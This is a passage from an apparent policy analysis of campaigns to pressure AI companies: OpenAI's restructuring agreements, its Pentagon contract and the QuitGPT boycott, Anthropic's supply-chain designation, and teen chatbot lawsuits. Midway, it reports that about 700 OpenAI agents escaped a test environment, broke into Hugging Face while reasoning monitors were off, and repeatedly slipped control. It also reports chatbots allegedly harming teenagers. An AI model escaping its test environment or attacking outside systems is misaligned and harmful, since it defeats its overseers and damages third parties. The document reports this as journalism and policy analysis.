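The charity also keeps a Safety and Security Committee, a group of its own board members who oversee how the PBC develops and releases models. The PBC must sign a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over actions relating to safety and security. The committee can demand measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its members. The PBC must give the charity the staff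 and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the charity's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree.

The officials kept some ways to check on OpenAI. Senior PBC executives must be available to Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the charity's board must be available to it twice a year. The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. The charity must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to a weakening of its own rights. Any dispute goes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

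That makes the agreements much stronger than a published policy, but the wording leaves some gaps. The committee's right of approval has to match "current practice" before the restructuring, but the September 2024 document that defined the committee's powers is not public. The charity's control depends on a special class of shares, Class N, which the memorandum allows the charity's board to give up. The memorandum also sets no fine for a breach.

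### A better deal than the plan, a worse one than before

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the result "a substantial improvement" on the December plan but contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Both judgements are reasonable, because the result can be better than the December plan and still conflict with the mission.

| | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
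|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Charity's control | Over management | None | Approval of safety decisions; sole right to appoint PBC directors |
| Charity governs AGI once built | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop competing with, and assist, a safer project close to AGI | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, through OpenAI's charter |
| Charity's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19%, no profits above the caps | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant for more shares; no profits above the caps |

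If the attorneys general had done nothing and OpenAI had carried out its first plan, the charity would have become a minority shareholder with a grants budget, and its directors could not have stopped a model release. The attorneys general would also have lost nearly all their power over the business, because they supervise charities but not public benefit corporations. Compared with that outcome, the October agreements look like a considerable success.

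The deal's terms look like a defeat compared with the old structure. The charity no longer directs the company, and shareholders can now remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of them in any twelve months. Almost everyone on the charity's board also sits on the PBC's board, so most of the people meant to restrain the company also run it. Public Citizen condemned the deal on the day it closed.

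The exchange of the caps for a larger stake is harder to judge, since OpenAI has not published the caps or the size of the warrant. A simplified calculation shows what the answer depends on. Let V be the total profit that OpenAI eventually pays out, and K the amount at which investors reach their caps. If the charity used to hold 2%, it would have received

0.02V when V is at most K, and 0.02K + (V − K) when V is larger.

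Excluding the warrant, the charity now receives 0.26V, which equals what it would have received under the old arrangement when V is about 1.3 times K. If K were $1 trillion and OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the charity would get $260 billion under the new arrangement and $20 billion under the old one. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the charity would get $1.3 trillion under the new arrangement and about $4 trillion under the old one. The new terms are better for the charity if OpenAI becomes a very successful company, and worse if it comes close to what its founders imagined, which is the case they had in mind when they introduced the caps. The warrant helps only if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which Not For Private Gain fears will give the charity a reason to favour speed.

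How much the campaigners saved depends partly on how effective the old control had been. The charity's board had used it once, in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff and investors revolted, and Altman was back within five days. After that, nobody could be sure the board would dare to overrule the company again. A narrower right that officials check every quarter could be more useful than a broad one that the board is afraid to use. Not For Private Gain accepts that the attorneys general may supervise OpenAI more closely than before.

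### Is OpenAI keeping the terms?

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed each of the 20 terms. It found OpenAI compliant on five, including the charity's right to appoint directors, and presumed compliance on eight more because nothing public suggested otherwise. It judged OpenAI partly compliant on protecting teenagers and potentially noncompliant on three terms. It could not assess one term, and the other two were not yet due. These findings are fairly mild, given that the reviewers oppose the restructuring. Their main difficulty was that the contract with the safety committee, the support agreement with the charity and the meetings with officials are private.

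The best evidence that the safety terms work is Kolter's testimony in Musk's case against OpenAI in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and had met no resistance from the company. This is impressive because delays are so costly to an AI developer. However, the length of the delays and the reasons for them are not public, and the committee had similar powers before the deal.

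In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that about 700 AI agents running on its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it was not required. OpenAI had not been running its monitors of the models' reasoning on those tests, and it took about a week to realise that its agents were responsible. It is not public whether the safety committee knew of the earlier warnings. Not For Private Gain treats the incident as a reason to doubt that the PBC puts the mission first on safety, as its certificate requires. An accident alone doesn't prove that profit influenced anyone's decisions, but it is hard to see how a handful of part-time directors could have caught this one. The reviewers found no sign that the charity had any staff dedicated to overseeing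 the company.

OpenAI has also made its enforceable promises narrower than its voluntary ones. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code. Its older Preparedness Framework commits it to stop developing a model that reaches critical abilities in certain fields, and to work with outside evaluators. The new framework leaves out the first promise and says only that OpenAI may seek outside input. Only the new framework exposes the company to penalties under SB 53, a California law that seemed likely to create this incentive to make modest promises.

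OpenAI has met the agreement's requirements for the make-up of its board. It had a year to find a second director who would serve only on the charity's board, and it appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critics' assessment published on the agreement's first anniversary, says OpenAI has met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", because nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards. Two directors who joined in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The assessment also objects to a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, signed about two months after the agreement, because Altman and another director held shares in Cerebras. The agreement requires most PBC directors to be independent, but the PBC's board decides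 which directors qualify as independent.

The first public report on the mission was due in late October 2026, but OpenAI had apparently not published it by early December. The charity has also been slow to make grants. A tax filing valued its shares and warrant at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, which made it the richest charity in the United States, as IT之家 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), drawing on the New York Times. It gave away about $41 million that year. But it had owned the new shares for only two months of 2025, and it approved $1 billion in grants in the eight months to December 2026.

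Bonta had promised to watch OpenAI closely. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI (2026) asked him to revisit the deal in light of evidence from Musk's trial. Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and sued on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the charity and the PBC as defendants. It relies on the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which would apply even without the 2025 agreement. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and answered subpoenas mostly with public material. If that is right, regular meetings with the company have not given Bonta's office the information it wanted. OpenAI replied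 that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

OpenAI's planned stock market listing will be the next test of the charity's control. The company is preparing to list in 2027, and its latest funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the committee's contract will survive the listing.

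### What the campaigners added

The attorneys general could have negotiated all of this without any letters. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), issued when the deal closed, the California attorney general said his office had been investigating for a year and a half. The investigation therefore began around April 2024, a year before the petition and eight months before OpenAI announced its plan. Bonta credited the concessions to his office's own negotiations. Musk's lawsuit was a separate threat. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to freeze the conversion but offered an early trial. OpenAI also had its own reason to strengthen the charity's voting rights, which it was considering in February as a defence against a takeover.

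Some evidence suggests that campaigners had an influence. Public Citizen made its first request before the date Bonta gives for the start of the inquiry, so campaigners may have helped to prompt it, although the order of events doesn't prove a connection. OpenAI reversed course 25 days after the petition and less than two weeks after the Not For Private Gain letter became public, and it named civic leaders as a reason. It may have given that reason because listening to civic leaders sounds better than yielding to two officials who could sue.

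The campaigners' influence is clearest in the details of the agreements. Not For Private Gain had argued from the start that the charity must be able to overrule the company, and the safety committee's right of approval allows this in one area. Not For Private Gain also wanted OpenAI to keep the promise in its charter to help a safer rival that was close to AGI. A lawyer in Jennings's office described the charter as one of the key concessions. The larger coalition did less well. OpenAI transferred nothing to independent nonprofits, and the charity holding the $130 billion stake has nearly the same board as the company.

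OpenAI probably accepted some demands and not others because of how much each would have taken from investors. Letting the charity appoint the directors and review safety took little, but giving independent organisations up to $300 billion would have taken a great deal, and SoftBank's deadline would have made OpenAI resist it. The number of signatories does not seem to have mattered much.

The campaigners most likely gave the officials arguments, a list of terms to ask for and some public support for holding out. Bonta and Jennings are elected, and quietly approving the December plan would have been harder for them once fifty organisations in California had objected to it. But only the officials could threaten to block the plan. Without that threat, the letters might have had as little effect as the parliamentarians' letter to Google, so the case is better evidence of the influence of officials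 with a veto than of the influence of open letters.

Some of the same people have since gone to court without waiting for the attorney general. On 12 November 2026, four days before Bonta's suit, Public Citizen and three other groups brought an unfair-competition case against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). One of their lawyers, Tyler Whitmer, co-wrote Not For Private Gain's reviews.

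### Subpoenas to the critics

During the talks, OpenAI used its lawsuit with Musk, in which it had filed counterclaims, to send subpoenas demanding documents from nonprofits that had criticised it. NBC News counted at least seven recipients by October 2025. They included the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute, the youth-led AI policy group Encode, Whitmer's organisation Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and The Midas Project, which had moved on from Cognition and was publishing material on OpenAI's governance.

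Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project said OpenAI wanted, in effect, the name of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public the group had spoken to about the restructuring. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy had brought the subpoena to Calvin's home. He said it also asked for communications about SB 53, a bill then before California's legislature.

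Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained that several groups had joined the opposition to the restructuring after Musk sued, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were working with a competitor. He pointed out that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk. OpenAI's questions were fair, because Musk had bid for OpenAI, owned a rival, xAI, and had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015.

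But OpenAI could have asked much narrower questions about funding. A list of journalists would not show whether Musk was paying The Midas Project. Johnston said the group had received no money from Musk and would have told OpenAI so if asked. The request about SB 53 is even harder to connect with Musk's claims about the charity. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the subpoenas an attempt to intimidate, and OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote publicly that they did not seem great.

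Answering a broad subpoena takes lawyers' time, which is a heavy burden for a group as small as The Midas Project. Johnston said that insurers had turned the group down because of the dispute. Still, the groups kept campaigning. Calvin and Whitmer both signed Not For Private Gain's assessment of the deal in November 2025 and its review of OpenAI's compliance ten months later.

### Lever, delay and grade

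The reversal of May 2025 gets a grade of 2, because OpenAI had changed a plan and could have changed it back. The October agreements get a 3. The credit for that grade goes mainly to the attorneys general, and the campaigners share it only for the demands that the agreements adopted.

| Pressure | Lever | Delay | Response grade | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general's review | Regulators who could ask a court to block the deal | About 18 months, by Bonta's count | 3 | Agreements in force; California suing OpenAI under other laws |
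| Not For Private Gain's letters | Attorneys general | Under a month to the reversal, about six months to the agreements | 2 in May 2025, then 3 on safety decisions | Safety committee has delayed models; reviewers doubt that it has the staff it needs |
| EyesOnOpenAI's petition | Attorney general | 25 days to the reversal | 0 on moving assets to independent nonprofits | Charity's stake much larger than first planned; nine of its eleven directors also on the PBC's board |
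| Investors' funding conditions, for comparison | Investors | About a year from the first condition | 3 | Restructuring complete, profit caps gone, listing planned for 2027 |

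## OpenAI's Pentagon contract and the QuitGPT boycott, 2026

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI agreed to let the US military use its models on classified networks. Over the next three days users deleted ChatGPT in unusual numbers, employees criticised the deal in public, and the company went back to the Pentagon for new wording. Unlike the attorneys general, who could have blocked OpenAI's restructuring, customers and staff had no power to block this contract and could only leave or make the company fear that they would.

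### Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's signature

The Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Each was worth up to $200 million and covered prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Anthropic's model, Claude, was the only one then running on classified networks, according to Platformer's *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived*, a newsletter column whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee.

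Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what happened next, most of which the two sides agree on.

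In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill unsupervised, and that nobody had written surveillance law with AI in mind. For example, an agency can buy location records from a data broker, and a model can search them on a scale that human analysts could not. Platformer added that no federal statute governs autonomous weapons either, so accepting "all lawful uses" would allow a great deal.

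Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could expose military systems to sabotage. Or the Pentagon might treat Claude as indispensable and use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to compel Anthropic to supply it without limits.

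Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) listed three red lines for its contract with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Two were the same as Anthropic's, and the third ruled out high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms and to settle with Anthropic. But OpenAI still appeared to have profited from Anthropic's punishment for holding much the same position.

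The deal was less sudden than it looked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the Pentagon had begun working on an alternative while Anthropic's talks were deteriorating. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a document of 6 February in which OpenAI and the government agreed to expand the 2025 contract. OpenAI would probably have signed a similar deal anyway, but Anthropic's refusal made the timing look terrible.

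### Pledges, deletions and downloads

QuitGPT, a group that organises people to stop using ChatGPT, called the agreement "Trump's killer robot deal" on its website. It claimed 1.5 million participants and later more than 2.5 million. According to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026), that count included people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott on social media, so it could include people who kept using ChatGPT. KTVU reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, so even if all 2.5 million had left, OpenAI would have lost less than 0.3% of them.

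On Saturday 28 February, the day after the deal, deletions of the ChatGPT mobile app rose by 295%, according to figures from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower that Mint took from a TechCrunch report. US downloads of Claude rose by 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday, and Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store.

The 295% rise in deletions of the ChatGPT app is better evidence than QuitGPT's count, but the number of people it represents depends on how many delete the app on an ordinary day. If 10,000 do, the rise makes 39,500, and if 100,000 do, it makes 395,000. Deleting the app does not cancel a subscription or stop anyone using ChatGPT in a browser. Much of Friday had passed before OpenAI announced anything, so that day's rise in Claude downloads probably owed more to Anthropic's own fight with the government.

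The figures cover only one weekend, so they don't show how many of those people came back. The industry's later behaviour suggests the damage was limited. In April, Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* described how companies had hardly changed their message while the public grew more sceptical. Companies can also keep users who dislike them. One student told researchers that she felt she had to learn to use AI to stay competitive, even though it conflicted with her ethics.

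Research on boycotts gives OpenAI some reason for calm. In 2020, calls to boycott the food company Goya dominated social media after its chief executive praised Trump. Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu (2023) found in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* that Goya's sales rose by 22% because Trump's supporters bought more, and that the effect disappeared within three weeks. Households that strongly preferred the brand were less likely to boycott it. ChatGPT is in some ways easier to replace than a favourite food brand, since Claude and Gemini do much the same job, but long-standing users have years of conversations stored in it. KTVU reported analysts' advice to export them before leaving.

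Brayden King found that companies concede most often when coverage is heavy and their sales and reputation are already falling. Coverage of OpenAI was heavy, and the fight over its restructuring had hurt its reputation, but the company was still growing fast. One would therefore expect it to concede a little, as it did.

QuitGPT had also given OpenAI no way to end the boycott. The campaign proposed on its website to "make an example of ChatGPT" so that other chief executives would think twice before working with Trump. A boycott meant as punishment gives the target little reason to make any particular concession.

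The alternatives to ChatGPT also had military ties. QuitGPT suggested Gemini as one replacement, although Platformer had already reported that Google had accepted the "all lawful use" standard. In May, according to DW, Google, OpenAI and five other companies signed agreements to put their systems on classified networks. Claude was a more consistent choice, but Anthropic had objected to two uses, not to military work in general. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept, US Central Command used Claude in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, after Hegseth's ban.

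### Three days to new wording

The Decoder reported that some OpenAI employees publicly questioned the deal, and Townhall (2026) reported that almost 500 OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter about the dispute. TechRadar quoted Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, as saying the original contract "left legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new kinds of legal surveillance that AI could make possible.

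On Monday 2 March Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in an internal post, which he then shared on X, that the company should not have rushed the announcement. He wrote that OpenAI had been trying to calm the dispute, but "it just looked opportunistic and sloppy". According to Axios' sources, Altman had already approached Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, to rework the contract.

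The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". Axios pointed out that this left out information that brokers sell, such as people's locations, web browsing and finances. Under the new text, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, expressly including surveillance that relies on purchased personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services under this contract.

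The addition was an improvement because it dealt with the example that had worried Amodei, but it left several doubts that plainer wording could have removed. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" may not cover a system that collects Americans' data while looking for someone else. The restriction also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which a court could read as a reminder that the law applies or as a limit on the promise. OpenAI said that work for the NSA would need "a new agreement", while Altman called it "a follow-on modification", which sounds easier to get.

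The weapons clause did not change. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it could in principle relax the limit. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today. However, the wording OpenAI published gives a date for only one Pentagon policy, a 2023 directive on testing autonomous weapons.

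OpenAI's better argument was that its models would run only in the cloud, never on weapons, and that it would operate its own safety systems. This would rule out a drone that relies on the models to choose targets after losing its connection, but it is less reassuring about a weapon that stays connected.

A narrow complaint about data brokers led to an amendment in three days, but the "killer robot" complaint in QuitGPT's slogan led to no change. The boycott and the unrest among staff probably explain the speed of the amendment. People who had read the clause closely probably shaped its content, much as Not For Private Gain gave the attorneys general terms to ask for.

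The effects of customer and staff pressure are hard to separate. The Decoder named both as reasons why OpenAI acted. Altman apologized to employees first, and a company can replace a subscriber far more easily than a researcher like Brown, who could now go to a rival that had refused the Pentagon's terms. Staff pressure probably mattered at least as much as the larger and louder boycott, though the order of two posts does not prove it.

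The concession also required very little sacrifice. The Pentagon insisted that it had no intention of spying on Americans, and one official told Axios that the new language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". OpenAI kept its contract, and the Pentagon gave up something it said it did not want. In the cost comparison, C was close to zero, so even a small threat would have been enough.

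### What the contract papers show

On 8 September The Intercept published findings from more than 400 pages of contract papers, which it had sued the government to obtain. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, one of the groups that OpenAI subpoenaed during the restructuring, helped with the lawsuit.

Under a contract amendment dated 27 February, OpenAI places engineers with the military to help government staff install and use the system. The engineers may work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. OpenAI had publicly presented its engineers as a safeguard. They could do both jobs, but the unredacted text describes only help with installation and use. The government fully redacted the amendment's "System Oversight" section. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, though the government had not yet released the contracts for those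 companies' classified work.

Another document in the set calls for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning models that seldom decline a request. OpenAI told Biddle that this was an early Pentagon draft, that it had rejected the phrase and that the signed contract did not include it. The Pentagon agreed with this account. But The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the papers was labelled a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI.

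OpenAI's account may well be right, in which case the company turned down a military demand before any customer complained, and that counts in its favour. Outsiders cannot check, because OpenAI has not published the full contract. The final agreement still refers to "mission-focused" models, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*, and the government redacted large parts of it.

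The February amendment predates the March rewording, so it cannot show whether the Pentagon signed the new text. Axios reported on 3 March that the Pentagon had not yet signed it. In September an OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflected the company's red lines, including the ban on mass domestic surveillance.

The contract's wording changed, but there is no public evidence that practice changed. According to the Pentagon, there was no surveillance to stop. Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, had said that the contract simply permitted "all lawful use", according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but it would first have to notice the breach and be willing to lose the customer. Brown thought the new wording answered the original questions, but said the world should not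 have to depend on trust in AI companies or intelligence agencies.

### Google's staff and Project Maven

Google's employees had won much more in 2018. Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned. In June, roughly two months after the letter became public, Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. Days later it published AI principles that ruled out building weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. In October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles.

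The Maven campaign was easier to win for several reasons. Google's employees had one demand about one contract, and the company could meet it by letting the contract run out. That contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million, although Google hoped for much more later. OpenAI's staff were objecting to an agreement the company had just signed, with a government that had just punished a supplier for refusing its demands. Protest had also become riskier for employees. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins over its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

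In February 2025, Google removed the weapons pledge it had made in response to the Maven protest less than seven years earlier. OpenAI had deleted its own ban on "military and warfare" uses a year before that. Employees could object to these changes, but they had no contract or law to enforce the old rules, and the 2018 protesters had no leverage over a company whose staff had largely turned over. In the meantime, other contractors, including Palantir, had taken on Maven work, so the Pentagon didn't need Google. The 2018 protest changed Google for several years, but it may not have changed what the military did.

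Some OpenAI and Google employees also took their objections to court. On 13 March 2026 they filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Retired military officers, technology trade groups and 149 former judges also backed Anthropic. The brief set the employees against a customer of their employers, but while it could help Anthropic, it could not oblige OpenAI or Google to adopt Anthropic's limits. AI staff organised again in July 2026, with a petition about slowing AI development.

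### The government's pressure on Anthropic

The government applied far more pressure in this dispute than users or employees did, and it pushed Anthropic to drop limits that many campaigners wanted it to keep. As Anthropic's customer, the Pentagon could end a contract worth up to $200 million. It also used its regulatory powers to drive away other customers. Hegseth's order barred defence contractors from dealing with Anthropic even on non-military work, which Judge Lin called a "secondary boycott". The Rainforest Action Network had used the same method against Boise Cascade, but without any legal power over the timber company's customers.

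Anthropic told the court in Washington that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The threat was also nearly certain to be carried out, because Hegseth had set a specific hour. A company that weighed only these losses would probably have given in. Anthropic said that dropping the two limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". It may also have expected the courts to reduce the damage, and it would have had to explain to its staff why it had given in.

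On the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic did drop a different commitment, which was not to train more capable models unless it had already proven its safety measures. Platformer reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, effectively told Time that the commitment had come to feel like unilateral disarmament. Competitive pressure probably explains why Anthropic gave up this commitment but kept its two military limits. The training commitment put it at a greater disadvantage each time a rival released a stronger model, while the military limits had caused it little difficulty until the Pentagon objected to them.

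Rivals also made the Pentagon's threat credible, because Hegseth could truthfully tell Amodei that other vendors were available. Altman said OpenAI had the same worries about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but each company negotiated alone. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had each committed to keep limits on both uses as long as the others did, the Pentagon would have had to accept the limits or do without the leading American models. Campaigners spent that weekend punishing OpenAI for signing. A joint refusal would have helped them much more, but by then it was probably too late to arrange one.

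Anthropic sued on 9 March and had to bring two cases because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws. In California, Judge Lin ruled for the company, provisionally on 26 March and finally on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had punished it without first giving it a hearing. One of the laws concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic was an adversary. The government had also kept negotiating with the company after calling it a danger.

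That judgment cancelled the first designation, the order to contractors and the instructions nine agencies had issued. It did not require the Pentagon to buy anything, as the National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) points out. The government can still choose another supplier for ordinary reasons.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", which the majority read as including a supplier with no hostile intent. The majority thought the way Anthropic had trained Claude could constrain military operations. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges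 attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

The majority's reasoning is worse for campaigners than the original threats. A company could avoid retaliation for its opinions by keeping quiet, but it cannot keep a limit in its contracts without refusing to remove it. A campaign that asks a developer to restrict military uses is now asking it to risk exclusion from defence work.

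The ruling may not stand. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive. Until it rules, defence contractors must still comply with the second designation.

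### Grading the responses

OpenAI's rewording gets a 2. Contracts are legally enforceable, but only OpenAI can enforce this clause, which restricts what the Pentagon may do. Neither the boycotters nor the staff gained any right against OpenAI. QuitGPT's wider aim of deterring other companies gets a 0, since seven companies signed with the Pentagon about two months later.

The government's demand on Anthropic also gets two grades, because Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in the talks but refused to drop the last two.

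| Pressure | Lever | Delay | Response grade | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuitGPT and staff criticism of OpenAI's contract | Customers and employees | 3 days | 2 on surveillance wording; 0 on weapons wording and on leaving the contract | OpenAI says its signed agreement reflects the limits; full contract unpublished |
| Google staff against Project Maven, 2018 | Employees | About two months from the public letter | 2 | Contract not renewed; weapons pledge removed in 2025; Google now on classified networks |
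| Pentagon's demand that Anthropic accept all lawful uses, for comparison | The government as customer and regulator | Several months of talks, then a three-day ultimatum | 2 on most restrictions; 0 on the last two | One designation cancelled, the other in force; request for a rehearing pending |

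## Lawsuits over chatbots and children, 2024 to 2026

Parents who blame a chatbot for their child's death can sue, unlike the people who deleted ChatGPT over the Pentagon contract, who had no legal claim against OpenAI. A growing number of parents have sued since October 2024. Most of the early cases were against OpenAI and Character.AI, a smaller company whose app lets people chat with invented characters. Both companies changed their products for teenagers while families were suing them and officials were threatening penalties and new laws.

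### Character.AI and the Setzer case

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, became deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot named after a *Game of Thrones* character and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI on 22 October. She alleged that the company had no proper safeguards against such a relationship and did not respond adequately when Setzer wrote about self-harm (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). She also sued Google, which had rehired Character.AI's founders as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal, according to Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*.

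Character.AI published new safety measures within a day. Users who mentioned self-harm would see a pop-up directing them to a suicide-prevention line, all users would get a notice after an hour of chatting, and minors would get a more restricted model. The company had probably been preparing some of these measures already, since building them all would take longer than a day. In December two Texas families sued, and that week the company announced a separate model for teenagers and promised parental controls, which arrived in March 2025. After these changes, a 14-year-old could still talk to the same character for hours every day.

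On 29 October 2025, a year after Garcia's suit, Character.AI announced that it would stop open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, citing "questions that have been raised" about how teenagers should use the technology. On 7 January 2026 a court filing showed that the company, its founders and Google had agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others. They did not disclose the terms.

### OpenAI and the Raine case

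Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had begun using ChatGPT for homework, died by suicide in April 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had given their son information about suicide methods and drawn him away from his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing in its answer that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had pointed him to sources of help more than 100 times.

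On the day of the suit OpenAI wrote that parental controls were coming, and it launched them on 29 September. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable and receive an alert if the system detected signs of acute distress. On 16 September OpenAI announced a system that would estimate from people's use of ChatGPT whether they were under 18, and it began to introduce the system in January 2026.

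OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (18 August 2026) announced a separate version of ChatGPT that combines these measures. Users get it automatically if they give their age as 13 to 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18. It restricts content about suicide, blocks romantic chats and is meant to stop the chatbot from suggesting that it has feelings for the user, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT For Teens' With Stronger Safeguards* (2026).

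| Date | Pressure | Character.AI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Garcia sues | Pop-ups, time notices and a restricted model for minors, within a day | |
| December 2024 | Texas families sue; Texas attorney general opens an investigation | Separate teen model; parental controls promised | |
| 21 May 2025 | Judge lets most of Garcia's case proceed | | |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue, a day after 44 attorneys general write to AI companies about children | | Parental controls promised the same day |
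| 11 September 2025 | Federal Trade Commission demands information from both companies | | |
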